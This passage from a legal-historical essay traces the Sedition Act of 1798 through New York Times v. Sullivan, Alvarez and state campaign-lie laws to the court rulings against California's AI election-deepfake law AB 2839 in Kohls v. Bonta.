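The prosecutions closed some opposition papers. New York's *Time Piece* folded in 1798 after the government charged its editors, John Daly Burk and James Smith, under the common law. William Durrell gave up the *Mount Pleasant Register*, also in New York, after his arrest. Anthony Haswell spent two months in jail, which left his *Vermont Gazette* bankrupt. Granahan quotes him saying nine months later that he had come "almost to penury". Ann Greenleaf sold the *Argus* in 1800, even though the government had dropped its case against her. The buyer, however, replaced it with another Republican paper.

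New papers more than made up for those losses. Republican editors published 16% of the country's newspapers in 1795, 28% in 1798 and 40% after the Act passed, according to *Sedition Act of 1798*. These figures show that the law failed to suppress the Republican press as a whole, but not that it caused the growth, since the Republicans' share rose by 12 percentage points both before and after the Act. A count of newspapers also doesn't measure what their editors left out. Jefferson complained that he was afraid to write what he thought.

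Prison also made some defendants more prominent. Callender wrote a second volume of *The Prospect Before Us* in jail. Matthew Lyon published an account of his own trial and organised a lottery to help pay his fine. He had recently been re-elected when he was released in February 1799, and he went straight to Philadelphia to take his seat, where he survived a Federalist attempt to expel him from the House. His re-election shows that voters in one Vermont district either rejected the jury's verdict or did not care about it.

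### How much the Act decided in 1800

The Federalists slightly enlarged their House majority in the first elections after the Act, held in 1798 and 1799, when anger at France was still strong. If voters repudiated the Act, they did so in later elections.

Jefferson won the presidency in 1800 by 73 electoral votes to Adams's 65. *Sedition Act of 1798* lists the Act among the causes of Adams's defeat, along with high taxes, the Jay Treaty and fear of a full war with France. Bird argues that the prosecutions contributed to the Federalist party's collapse, and Madison thought at the time that the Federalists were working towards their own destruction. But in most states the legislature chose the electors, so there was no national vote from which to judge opinion on a single law. The Federalists were also fighting among themselves, as Alexander Hamilton's pamphlet against Adams showed.

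New York's 12 electors decided the election. They had supported Adams in 1796 but went to Jefferson after Republicans won the state legislature in the spring of 1800. The usual explanation for that victory is Aaron Burr's skilful campaign in New York City, but the Act may also have helped the Republicans. Jabez Hammond, an early historian of the state's politics, believed that the sight of Jedidiah Peck, the legislator arrested over his petition, travelling to the city as a prisoner had done more for them than a hundred campaigners could. Hammond was well informed, but his account does not measure the effect on votes. The Act probably hurt the Federalists in a close election that they might have lost anyway.

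### Expiry, pardons and refunds

In February 1801, after losing the election, some Federalists tried to renew the Act, but the House narrowly refused and it expired on 3 March. Their attempt casts some doubt on the suspicion that Federalists had chosen the expiry date purely for party advantage, because Jefferson's administration would have had the power to enforce a renewed Act.

Annenberg Classroom's *Sedition Act Of 1798 Expires* says that Jefferson pardoned everyone convicted under the law. By his own account, he freed everyone still facing punishment or prosecution because he considered the law as void as an order to worship a golden idol. He pardoned David Brown, still in prison for his liberty pole, on 12 March, and Callender four days later. Callender had already served his nine months, so he mainly gained the return of his $200 fine. He waited months for the money, and the delay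 helped turn him against Jefferson.

Congress took much longer to repudiate the Act. On 4 July 1840, 18 years after Lyon's death, it ordered the Treasury to pay his heirs $1,060.96, the amount of his fine and costs, with interest. It repaid Haswell's family for his $200 fine in 1844 and Cooper's family for his $400 fine in 1850. The House committee that recommended paying Lyon's heirs called the Act unconstitutional because Congress had used a power never delegated to it. Kentucky had given the same reason, which left open whether Vermont could have fined Lyon for the same letter.

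The Supreme Court did not rule on the Act while it was in force. Defendants convicted in federal trial courts then had no general right to appeal to the Supreme Court, and no trial judge let a jury consider whether the law was constitutional. At least four of the six justices (William Paterson, Samuel Chase, James Iredell and William Cushing) defended the Act or its principles in court, so the Court would probably have upheld the Act if a case had reached it in 1799. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Court finally endorsed the view that the Act had violated the First Amendment.

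### The states' own power over the press

Kentucky's third resolution accepted that some government could restrict abuses of the press, but held that the states had kept the right to judge "how far the licentiousness of speech and of the press may be abridged". The Jack Miller Center's *Virginia and Kentucky Resolutions* therefore cautions against reading the protests as a general theory of free speech, because they concerned the narrower question of federal authority.

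Charles Pinckney, the South Carolina senator who wanted federal juries drawn by lot, made the same distinction in a newspaper essay during the 1800 campaign, arguing that libel cases belonged only in state courts, whose judges he called "impartial and independent men". Madison also wrote that federal officials could defend their reputations under the same laws and in the same courts as everyone else.

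If Kentucky's objection to federal power was the whole case against the Sedition Act, the Act's failure is little guide to state laws on AI content. Under Kentucky's theory, Montana's legislature would be entitled to decide how far campaigns could use deepfakes. Senator Schiff's proposed federal ban on fraudulent AI ads would be constitutionally doubtful, but so would most modern federal criminal law.

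The First Amendment now restricts the states as well as the federal government. In *Barron v. Baltimore* (1833), the Supreme Court held that the Bill of Rights did not bind the states. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, forbids states to deprive any person of liberty without due process of law. In *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), the Court assumed that this "liberty" included the freedoms of speech and the press, and its later decisions made the assumption a rule. In 1918, before *Gitlow*, Montana could send a salesman to prison for calling the food regulations a joke, and he had no established First Amendment defence against the state. Dan Bartel could invoke the First Amendment when he challenged Montana's deepfake law in 2026.

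If the First Amendment had merely left the press to the states, applying it against them would make little sense, because a rule about which government holds a power does not limit how that government uses it. The Fourteenth Amendment resolves this difficulty by protecting persons rather than the boundary between governments, though courts still have to decide how much liberty it protects. Justice Robert Jackson argued in 1952 that states should have more room than Congress to punish libel, but the Court has generally held both to the same standard.

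As early as 1789, Madison proposed an amendment that would have forbidden the states to violate freedom of conscience, freedom of the press or jury trial in criminal cases. The House approved it, but the Senate dropped it. Madison cannot have believed that states were inherently harmless to the press.

### The historians' dispute

James Morton Smith's *Freedom's Fetters* (1956) was the standard history of the prosecutions for decades. Smith believed that the First Amendment had abolished the crime of seditious libel, and that the Federalists had therefore betrayed a principle Americans already held.

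Four years later Leonard Levy argued in *Legacy of Suppression* that there had been no such principle to betray. Most of the founding generation, he wrote, understood press freedom as the English did, and Republicans developed the broader, modern theory of free speech only when the Act threatened them. Levy partly retreated in *Emergence of a Free Press* (1985). He accepted that newspapers before 1798 had attacked officials much more freely than the law allowed, but he still doubted that the framers had meant to abolish the crime of seditious libel.

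Levy distrusted what Republicans wrote during the controversy because they had an obvious motive, but he said earlier statements would be less suspect. Bird looked for such statements and found that Thomas Adams, the Boston editor whom the government later charged, had written in the 1780s that newspapers "should never be punished" in political matters. William Duane had campaigned against criminal libel laws in London in the mid-1790s. Schafer, who thinks Bird has displaced a meaningful part of Levy's work, admits that some of Bird's examples are more convincing than others. Opposition editors are also a poor sample of the country, so their statements show that the broad view existed before 1798 but not that most Americans held it.

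In a 1970 article, Walter Berns argued that the Republicans were defending state power more than free speech, partly because Southern slaveholders feared a strong national government. He credited Federalists rather than Republicans with making libel law more liberal, first through the Act itself and later through Hamilton's argument for Harry Croswell.

This view has much to support it, and the Jack Miller Center partly shares it. The truth defence that New York adopted in 1805 was closer to the Sedition Act than to Hay's essay. But Berns's account does not explain Hay, Wortman or Madison's argument about elections, none of which was only about the rights of states. Madison had also answered the claim that the Act was a reform. He granted its drafters "the merit of good intentions" for softening the common law, then asked why the improvements should last less than three years. If federal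 courts could punish libel without a statute, as many Federalists believed, the old rule that truth was no defence would return on 4 March 1801. He also noticed that Federalists sometimes praised the Act as mild and sometimes justified it as a severe measure for a crisis. Federalists partly answered him a year later by trying to renew the Act, but by then the trials had shown how little the truth defence protected defendants.

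### Three possible lessons

People who cite the Sedition Act as a warning can mean that Congress had no power to pass it, that no government should have such a power, or that the Federalists used a legitimate power badly.

The argument that Congress lacked the power to pass the Act has the best support in the official record, from the Kentucky Resolutions to the refund of 1840, but it is the least useful today. The Fourteenth Amendment now applies the First Amendment to the states as well, and few people who invoke the Resolutions against a deepfake law would accept their conclusion that Congress cannot punish bank fraud.

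Hay and Wortman argued against any such power. They were a minority even among Republicans, but their reasons apply as much to a governor as to a president. They wanted to abolish the government's power to punish criticism of itself. Wortman would have let officials sue over personal libels, and neither man was defending forged documents, so their argument applies to a deepfake law only to the extent that the law punishes such criticism.

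The trials partly support the argument about bad administration. Drawing jurors by lot and putting the burden of proof on the government would have helped Cooper and Callender. But a New York court under a Republican chief justice treated Croswell no better, and First World War juries convicted people for opinions even though the government had to prove falsity. Better procedure can make a verdict more reliable when the question is whether a recording is genuine, but it could not have helped Lyon's jury work out how a candidate might oppose a president without intending to lower voters' opinion of him.

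## Protected falsehood: the rule that grew from the Act's failure

On 29 March 1960 *The New York Times* printed a full-page advertisement headed "Heed Their Rising Voices", paid for by a committee raising money to defend Martin Luther King Jr. The advertisement accused the authorities in Montgomery, Alabama, and other southern cities of violence against civil rights protesters. Some of its details were wrong. It named the wrong song in describing a protest at the state capitol, and it falsely said that officials had padlocked a college dining hall to starve the students. *The Enduring Significance of New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (Barbas, 2024) reports that the newspaper broke its own policy by not checking the text.

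L. B. Sullivan, the commissioner in charge of Montgomery's police, sued for libel. The advertisement had not mentioned him, but he said readers would take "police" to mean him. The libel law of the time resembled the rules Samuel Chase had applied in 1800. Courts presumed that a damaging statement was false and had done harm, and a publisher usually had to prove it true "in all its particulars". In November 1960 an all-white jury awarded Sullivan $500,000, then the largest libel verdict in the country's history.

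Other officials copied him, and by 1964 they had brought 17 suits against northern news organisations, seeking more than $288 million in total. The *Times* ordered its staff to stay out of Alabama to avoid further trouble, so it had no reporter in one of the main centres of the civil rights movement.

### How the Sedition Act entered the case

Herbert Wechsler, the Columbia law professor who represented the *Times* in the Supreme Court, faced a long line of rulings that the First Amendment did not protect libel. He argued that this case differed from ordinary libel because Alabama, by letting a commissioner recover damages for criticism of "police", had turned a remedy for private reputation into "a device for insulating government against attack". That revived seditious libel, with an official suing in place of a prosecutor.

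In March 1964 the Court ruled unanimously for the *Times*. Justice William Brennan's opinion, which Solomon quotes at length in *History Speaks*, relied heavily on James Madison, citing the Virginia Resolutions, the report of 1800, and a speech in which Madison told Congress that "the censorial power is in the people over the Government". Brennan acknowledged that the Court had never ruled on the Sedition Act, but wrote that the attack on it "has carried the day in the court of history". He cited Jefferson's pardons, the repaid fines, the later opinions of several justices, and an 1836 Senate report in which John C. Calhoun assumed that nobody still doubted the Act was invalid.

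The Court treated the political rejection of the Act almost as if it were a precedent, and some of the evidence did not fully support Brennan's argument. The committee that recommended repaying Matthew Lyon's heirs had objected that Congress lacked the power to pass the Act, an objection that had no bearing on what Alabama could do. Brennan replied that the Fourteenth Amendment had removed the difference between Congress and the states. His reply is legally sound, but the "broad consensus" he described was partly about federal power.

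He also wrote that Sullivan's verdict was a hundred times the maximum fine under the Sedition Act. He had used the $5,000 maximum from section 1, which covered conspiracies. The maximum for writings was $2,000, so the verdict was 250 times as large and he had understated his case.

### Libel of government and actual malice

The less famous of the two rules in *Sullivan*, that a government cannot be libelled at all, gives more protection. Brennan quoted a 1923 Illinois ruling that threw out Chicago's suit against the *Chicago Tribune* for reporting that the city was broke. He held that Alabama could not get round this principle by treating an attack on a police force as an attack on the man who ran it. The rule has no exception for deliberate lies. If a blogger invents a story that the state treasury is empty, the state cannot sue or prosecute him for damaging its reputation.

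Officials can still sue over attacks on their own reputations. But they must now prove that the statement was false and that the publisher acted with actual malice, meaning that he knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Later cases define recklessness as publishing a statement despite serious doubts about its truth.

Brennan could have chosen a rule against carelessness, the usual standard in injury cases. Barbas gives a practical reason he did not: the *Times* had been careless and would have lost. He also needed a compromise, because three justices wanted to protect all criticism of officials, true or false. Brennan's stated reason was that mistakes are inevitable in free debate. Critics who must guarantee every fact will keep quiet even about true things if they doubt they can prove them in court or cannot afford to try. John Nicholas had given the House the same warning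 in 1798.

Thomas Cooper would have done much better under this rule. The prosecution would have had to show that he knew Jonathan Robbins was not an American, and he seems to have believed that Robbins was. The rule leaves people hurt by careless falsehoods with nothing, a harm Brennan thought worth accepting. In 1967 the Court extended the rule to public figures outside government. In 1974 it declined to extend it to private people because they have fewer chances to answer back, as Bomboy (2026) explains in *During final opinions week, the Supreme Court quietly upheld a free press*. Private people need to prove only negligence to recover for the harm they suffered, though punitive damages over a matter of public concern still require actual malice.

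Private plaintiffs can win large sums. In August 2026 an Alabama jury awarded $9.25 million to Kai Spears, a former college basketball player whom the *Times* had wrongly placed at the scene of a fatal shooting. Kennedy (2026) reports that the verdict was the paper's first libel defeat in more than 60 years.

### *Garrison v. Louisiana*

*Sullivan* was a civil case, and it did not settle whether a state could jail someone for libelling an official. The Court took up that question later in 1964. Jim Garrison, the district attorney in New Orleans, had told a press conference that the city's eight criminal court judges were lazy and took too many holidays. He added that their refusal to pay for his vice investigations raised questions about "racketeer influences". Louisiana convicted him under a law that punished even true statements if the speaker made them out of ill will.

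The Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may not punish true criticism of an official's public conduct, whatever the motive, and may punish false criticism only if the speaker acted with actual malice. Brennan reasoned that people who speak out of hatred may still honestly believe what they say. William Paterson had asked Lyon's jury whether Lyon could have had any aim except to make the president odious, but *Garrison* allows a critic to have that aim.

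But *Garrison* did not abolish criminal libel. Brennan wrote that the deliberate lie has no constitutional protection, because using a known falsehood as a political tool is at odds with democratic government. New Hampshire still has a criminal libel law. In 2018 police there charged Robert Frese over an online comment accusing their chief of covering up for a corrupt officer, then dropped the case. A federal appeals court upheld the law in 2022 because it covered only statements the speaker knew to be false, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Frese's appeal.

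### Xavier Alvarez's medal

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, introduced himself at a meeting as a retired Marine who held the Medal of Honor. He had never served. He was convicted under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a federal crime to lie about receiving a military decoration. If deliberate lies had no First Amendment protection, as *Garrison* seemed to imply, his conviction would stand.

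In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), six of the nine justices voted to strike down the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of them, said that falsity alone does not take speech outside the First Amendment. He reasoned that the earlier cases had all involved some further harm, such as damage to a reputation or a fraud victim's loss, while the Stolen Valor Act required none. He added that the government could have exposed false claims by publishing a list of real medal recipients. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, applied a less strict test that weighed the harm to speech against the law's benefits. He thought a narrower law might be constitutional, and in 2013 Congress enacted one that covers only people who lie about medals to gain money or another tangible benefit.

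Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas. He saw no value in lies about medals, and whether someone holds one is easy to check. Yet he warned of "broad areas" in which punishing supposed falsehoods would create an unacceptable danger of suppressing the truth, and Breyer repeated the warning in his own opinion. Alito's examples included history, the social sciences and other matters of public concern. He accepted that statements on these subjects can be true or false, but argued that it is "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth" because officials could use the power for political ends.

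Breyer applied the point to elections. He wrote that a lie told in a campaign is more likely than most to change what people do, but that prosecuting it is also more dangerous, because the prosecution could change the election result.

### Three laws against campaign lies

More than a dozen states then had laws against lying in campaigns. Ohio's made it a crime, punishable by up to six months in jail, to publish a false statement about a candidate knowing it was false or with reckless disregard for the truth. In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned billboards saying that Congressman Steve Driehaus had voted for "taxpayer-funded abortion". The group based this claim on his vote for President Obama's health care law. Driehaus complained to the state elections commission that the claim was untrue, and a panel voted two to one that there was probable cause to believe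 the group had broken the law. The billboard company refused to put up the signs because it feared legal trouble. Driehaus lost the election and withdrew his complaint, so the commission never decided who was right.

The two sides disagreed about how to describe a law whose text everyone could read, much as Cooper and Chase had disagreed about whether the army was a "standing" one. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the group could challenge the Ohio law without waiting for a prosecution. Two years later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, a federal appeals court struck the law down. Anyone could file a complaint, and Ohio did not screen out frivolous ones before the accused had to respond. The commission might find probable cause days before a vote and not clear the speaker until weeks afterward. The law also covered trivial falsehoods and applied to companies that merely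 carried someone else's message.

Another appeals court ruled against Minnesota's law in 2014. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson*, groups campaigning against school taxes had faced complaints over their claims about ballot measures. A ballot measure has no reputation, so the state could not defend the law as a kind of defamation rule and argued instead that it protected voters from fraud. The judges applied strict scrutiny, found the evidence of harm weak, and thought that opponents were using complaints as a campaign tactic.

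North Carolina's law, passed in 1931, punished "derogatory reports" about candidates. In 2020 Josh Stein, the state's attorney general, ran an advertisement saying that his opponent, a local prosecutor, had left 1,500 rape kits on a shelf. The opponent said that police, not prosecutors, were responsible for testing the kits. An investigation into the advertisement continued well after Stein won, and in 2022 a grand jury asked prosecutors to prepare charges. In *Grimmett v. Freeman* (2023) a third appeals court held that the law was probably unconstitutional. As written, it allowed the state to convict someone for a true statement made recklessly, which *Garrison* forbids. It also punished only the campaign falsehoods that politicians most dislike, those that hurt their own chances.

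All three laws failed even though the legislatures had written actual malice into them. In a defamation trial, that standard protects a speaker when the verdict comes. But the Ohio group lost its billboards long before any verdict, and Stein's campaign spent more than two years answering investigators. A state could fix some of these faults with a faster procedure and a better filter for complaints, but officials would still have to decide, during an election, whether a vote for a health care law was a vote to fund abortion.

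### Which lies remain punishable

All nine justices in *Alvarez* agreed that the law may punish many particular lies, although the six in the majority rejected the dissenters' view that lies are generally unprotected. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) repeats several examples of such lies from Kennedy's opinion.

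| Falsehood | Reason the law can punish it |
|---|---|
| Defamation | An identifiable person loses their good name |
| False portrayals that invade privacy | A particular person suffers, even if the portrayal is not defamatory |
| Fraud | The liar obtains money or something else of value |
| Perjury | Courts decide people's rights on sworn testimony |
| Lies to officials on official business | They can send an investigation or a decision astray |
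| Posing as a government officer | People obey and trust officers, and the pretence exploits that |
| Lies about when, where or how to vote | A person who believes them may lose their vote |

The last of these has the least case law behind it. In 2018 the Supreme Court remarked that states may forbid messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures, but only in a footnote to a case about clothing at polling stations.

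Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, sorts election lies by their subject. Lies about the government are protected, even when deliberate, under *Sullivan*'s first rule. Lies about a candidate can be punished as defamation if they meet the actual malice standard, but courts have been hostile to broader bans. Lies about voting procedure are the best subject for a special, narrow law, since the correct date of an election is not a matter of political opinion.

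In 2024, California's legislators gave examples of three kinds of political fake: a candidate taking a bribe, an insecure voting machine, and a wrong polling place. When the Eastern District of California blocked most of their law, it cited *Sullivan* for the principle that even deliberate lies about the government are protected. That principle covers the voting machine example, but it is a weaker argument for protecting the fake bribe, which concerns a person whom *Sullivan* allows to sue.

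### One bribe under three laws

Suppose a blogger writes that Governor Ruth Hale took $10,000 from a paving company. The story is false. He got it from her former driver and didn't check it, but he believed it.

Under the Sedition Act, with Hale as president, the government would have prosecuted the blogger at public expense. He would have had to prove that Hale took the money. Since she did not, his honest belief would have helped him only if the jury accepted that he lacked bad intent. A judge who instructed jurors as Paterson did would have invited them to infer bad intent from the accusation itself.

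Under defamation law, Hale has to bring the case herself. She can prove that the story is false and that it damaged her, but she will lose because the publisher was only careless in failing to check his source and had no serious doubts about the story. If the driver had told him "I made it all up" before he published, she would probably win. The money would go to her, most likely long after the election.

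A campaign-lie law like Ohio's uses nearly the same test, so it should penalize the liar but not the honest blogger. But Hale doesn't have to sue or show that her reputation suffered. She or one of her supporters files a complaint, and a commission appointed by politicians decides, possibly in the last week of the campaign, whether there is probable cause. If her opponent quotes the blogger, her supporters can then respond by quoting the commission. The honest blogger may take his post down in October and not be cleared until December.

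The results differ more if he writes only that "Hale's administration is rotten with bribery". The Sedition Act covered that sentence. Hale would struggle to sue over it, because it attacks her government and accuses nobody by name. Whether a campaign-lie law applies would depend on how the commission reads it.

### The case against *Sullivan*

Justice Thomas is the ruling's most persistent critic on the Court. In *Kathrine Mae McKee v. William H. Cosby, Jr*, Thomas (2019) agreed that the Court should not hear an appeal by a woman who had accused the comedian Bill Cosby of rape and who said that his lawyer's letter had defamed her. But he urged the Court to reconsider *Sullivan* in a suitable case. As Schafer (2022) explains in *A Response to Justice Thomas*, Thomas argues that the common law did not require public figures to prove actual malice when the states ratified the First Amendment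 in 1791 or the Fourteenth in 1868. If anything, he argues, it treated libels on officials as more serious than other libels. He also points out that the Supreme Court had repeatedly said that libel was a matter for the states. In his view, opposition to the Sedition Act, a federal criminal law against criticising the government, does not show that anyone wanted to limit private lawsuits in state courts.

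That last point is strong, since even Madison and Tunis Wortman accepted that officials could sue over libels.

Schafer replies that Thomas relies too much on English law, which the Revolution had discredited. In 1735 a New York jury acquitted the printer John Peter Zenger of libelling the colonial governor, although truth was not then a defence, and many newspapers printed extracts from accounts of the trial. Thomas also cites medieval statutes that protected peers and judges, but these had fallen into disuse. He quotes *Commonwealth v. Clap*, a Massachusetts case of 1808, for the view that false attacks on officials and candidates are "most dangerous to the people". Schafer points out that the same court said publishing the truth about a candidate, with the honest intention of informing people, was not libel, an exception the English courts had never allowed.

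Thomas has the stronger argument on the narrow question, since *Clap* still allowed a state to punish false statements about candidates and did not mention actual malice. The court reasoned that the people might be deceived and reject their best citizens, a rationale that could appear in any modern law on campaign lies. But Thomas overstates how sharply the law changed in 1964. Some state courts had already begun to protect honest mistakes about public men, and Brennan borrowed from a 1908 Kansas decision that did so. This history fits Schafer's broader claim, that early Americans were adapting libel law to a republic, better than the idea that *Sullivan* swept away a settled rule.

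Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the criticism in 2021, is more concerned with present conditions. He wrote that it was "far from obvious" whether *Sullivan*'s rules still encourage people to take part in self-government or frighten them away from public life. As a professor, Kagan had worried that the Court had extended the rule too far, though she thought *Sullivan* itself was right. Concern for ordinary people who end up in the news by accident is a much stronger reason to narrow the category of public figures than to make it easier for a governor to sue.

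Even if Thomas's argument prevailed, the rule against punishing libel of government could survive, because he separates the Sedition Act from private lawsuits. In 2014 he wrote the unanimous opinion that let the Susan B. Anthony List challenge Ohio's law, and he noted that an opponent's complaint can take up a campaign's time and resources in the crucial days before a vote.

### Where the challenge stands in late 2026

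Critics outside the Court have continued to oppose *Sullivan*. In *The Case Against New York Times v. Sullivan*, published in May, the political scientist Carson Holloway (2026) accuses the Court of overturning the traditional understanding of press freedom. The law professor Alan Dershowitz asked the justices to overrule the decision. He said that CNN had defamed him by cutting a statement he made while defending President Trump at the 2020 impeachment trial. The lower courts had found no evidence that CNN's commentators doubted their own account of what he said.

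The Supreme Court, which needs four votes to accept a case, refused to hear Dershowitz's on 29 June 2026. Thomas (2026) dissented in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc* in little more than a page, joined only by Gorsuch.

Trump, who promised in 2016 to "open up" the libel laws, has a petition of his own before the U.S. Supreme Court, in a suit against CNN. The docket for *Donald J. Trump, Petitioner v. Cable News Network, Inc* (2026) shows that he filed it on 14 August and that the justices asked CNN to respond by 30 October. He had sued over the network's use of the phrase "Big Lie" for his claims about the 2020 election, and the appeals court held that he had not shown the phrase to be false. The justices could therefore decide the case on the old question of whether a statement is fact or opinion, without ruling on actual malice.

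On the Saturday before the midterms, a federal judge dismissed Trump's suit against *The Wall Street Journal* over its report on a birthday letter to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that bore Trump's name. Trump called the letter a fake. The Free Speech Center's *Amidst election noise, some good news for the First Amendment* (2026) quotes the judge's response that if a denial were enough to prove actual malice, public figures could block any story by denying it. Trump has appealed. Meanwhile, in a defamation case that the writer E. Jean Carroll won against him, his lawyers have argued that he did not speak with actual malice.

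## Viewpoint discrimination in AI content laws, and who has been pursued

Under the Sedition Act, a Republican could go to prison for inventing a cowardly deed by John Adams, but a Federalist editor could safely invent a brave one. This was viewpoint discrimination because the law favored one view of whether the president deserved respect. The Act also protected officeholders but not their challengers.

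Unlike the Sedition Act, AI content laws mostly don't favor incumbents, since they protect every candidate. But several still restrict criticism more than praise, as the Act did. Suppose Governor Ruth Hale's supporters make a fake video of her pulling a child from a flooded river, and her opponent's supporters make one of her walking away. Both videos mislead voters about her courage, but some state laws target only the second. The leading case on such a law is *Kohls v. Bonta*, from California.

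### The Harris parody

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then vice president and a presidential candidate. It combined real footage of Harris with an AI copy of her voice, which called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and said that Joe Biden had taught her to "carefully hide your total incompetence". Kohls put the word "PARODY" in the title. Elon Musk, the owner of X, reposted the video that day without saying it was a parody. According to Kohls's complaint, Musk's post received more than 100 million views.

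Two days later Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, wrote on X that manipulating a voice in an ad like this one "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks. On 17 September he signed AB 2839, the ban on deceptive election content, and AB 2655, which imposed duties on online platforms. He then posted that he had made the video illegal in California. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to their page on the case, *Kohls v. Bonta*.

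Newsom's posts are the best evidence of partisanship in the case. He saw an attack on his own party's candidate, said it should be illegal, and signed a law that he said covered it. Chavez-Ochoa, Widmalm-Delphonse and colleagues (2025), in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839*, add that an early version of the bill exempted satire and that the state Senate removed the exemption after Newsom's first post. If so, he may have influenced the final text. But this history also means that legislators were working on a bill before Newsom complained, so his anger at Kohls cannot fully explain it. Donald Trump, the Republican candidate, could also have used the law against a fake of his own voice.

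### What AB 2839 prohibited

The law applied to anyone who knowingly and with malice distributed election material that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record of something that had not happened. It covered four subjects:

- A candidate, if the fake was reasonably likely to harm "the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate".
- An official who runs elections, if the fake was likely to undermine confidence in a result falsely.
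- An elected official shown doing or saying something connected with an election, if either of those harms was likely.
- A voting machine, ballot or polling place, if the fake was likely to undermine confidence in a result falsely.

For everything except fakes of candidates, the 120-day ban continued for 60 days after the election, when a losing side might be disputing the count.

A satirist could avoid liability by adding a label in letters at least as large as any others on the screen. On Kohls's video, the label would have filled the frame. Candidates could also publish labelled fakes of themselves, and special rules applied to broadcasters and newspapers.

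Candidates, campaign committees, election officials and anyone who saw or heard a prohibited fake could sue the person who posted or reposted it. They could ask for damages or a court order, and if they won, the defendant would pay their legal fees. A supporter of Hale could therefore sue over a fake of her even if Hale herself found it funny.

### The Sedition Act in the plaintiffs' brief

The Babylon Bee, the satirical website that later defeated Hawaii's law, joined the case with Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer who blogs about politics. In March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers, Chavez-Ochoa and colleagues, opened their main brief with the Sedition Act. They called the act a "partisan tool" and accused California of legislating with "the same misguided zeal as the Federalists".

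This is an advocate's comparison, and it fits some parts of AB 2839 better than others. Both laws were meant to protect public confidence, but California relied on civil lawsuits rather than prison. The comparison also fits Kohls's own video poorly, because the Sedition Act did not protect the vice president and would probably have allowed his attack on Harris, who held that office.

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of California's AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, 15 days after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. His order relied partly on the rule from *New York Times v. Sullivan* that a government cannot be libelled. He wrote that "civil penalties for criticisms on the government" had no place in the American system.

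That rule helped Kohls little, because his video was about a particular politician. The script was a better defence, since few people would believe a candidate had really called herself a diversity hire in her own advertisement.

Mendez also thought the law could reach far beyond fakes like this one. He suggested that someone might sue over AI-generated estimates of voter turnout because they undermined confidence in the election result. That reading seems too broad, since the law covered false depictions of people and election equipment. He had a stronger main reason for blocking the law, which was that California had less restrictive ways to protect elections, including public replies and existing laws on defamation and privacy. He left in force only a requirement for spoken labels on audio recordings.

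### Viewpoint, speakers and the right to sue

Mendez ruled for the plaintiffs again on 29 August 2025, this time permanently. He found in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint. The law punished fakes that could harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, but not fakes that helped a candidate or increased confidence. For example, it covered a faked video of a broken voting machine but not one of the same machine passing a safety test.

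California could have argued from the law's text that it covered false praise too, but the order does not discuss this argument. The law applied to a fake of one candidate that was likely to harm the prospects of "a candidate", which need not mean the candidate shown. In a two-person race, a fake video of Hale rescuing a child harms her opponent's chances. But this reading would also have extended the law to almost any effective fake of a candidate, making its breadth harder to defend.

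Defamation law is also one-sided, because nobody can win damages for false praise. That makes sense because the law exists to compensate people whose reputations have been harmed. Mendez answered, much as Judge Park later did in Hawaii, that AB 2839 went beyond defamation and fraud because it required only likely harm. It also let people sue even if they had not been harmed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group supporting California, compared the law to rules against impersonating officials but conceded that it "sweeps more broadly".

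The judge's second objection was that the law treated speakers differently. Candidates could post labelled fakes of themselves, and broadcasters and websites did not owe damages for fakes that others had made. An ordinary person like Rickert had no such protection. The exemption for broadcasters is easy to explain, since a television station that carries hundreds of advertisements knows less about each one than its maker does. The exception for candidates is harder to justify. Hale could publish the river rescue with a label, but her critic could publish the opposite scene with a label only if it counted as satire or parody.

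Mendez considered the right to sue the most significant difference between AB 2839 and older laws. He wrote that the law let almost anyone "act as a censorship czar". Timothy Pickering at least had to persuade a federal prosecutor and a grand jury to bring a case under the Sedition Act, whereas AB 2839 let a partisan with a lawyer take a critic to court without asking any official. Private suits would have prevented a governor from controlling who was sued, but a wealthy campaign could have used its supporters to bring the cases.

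The judge also found the law too vague. He imagined an AI-made video of a candidate calling for open borders, which might attract some voters and repel others, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm her. This is hard to reconcile with his finding on viewpoint, because if no one can tell which fakes are harmful, it is difficult to know which side the law favours. But the person who decides to sue will usually think the fake hurts their candidate, so enforcement can still be biased even if the law's wording is unclear.

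California's lawyers had trouble applying the law. In 2024 they told the court that a voter could have concluded that the Harris video was real. In 2025 they argued that the law did not cover the plaintiffs' parodies because they were not presented as authentic. When Mendez asked at the hearing whether the law applied to the Harris video, the state's lawyer took no position, although the governor had said that it did on the day he signed the law.

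Mendez accepted that deepfakes threatened elections and that California had a compelling interest in protecting them. He ruled against the law because he thought the state could have passed a narrower one, for instance by letting only candidates whom a deepfake had actually harmed sue. California asked him to uphold the law if its lawful uses outnumbered its unlawful ones. He replied that viewpoint discrimination in the text of a law affects every use of it.

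His final order protects fewer people than his reasoning might suggest. The 2024 injunction had stopped the state's attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing the blocked provisions against anyone. The 2025 order stops them from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls, the Bee and Rickert only. Other Californians can still cite the decision if someone sues them.

### AB 2655 and platform immunity

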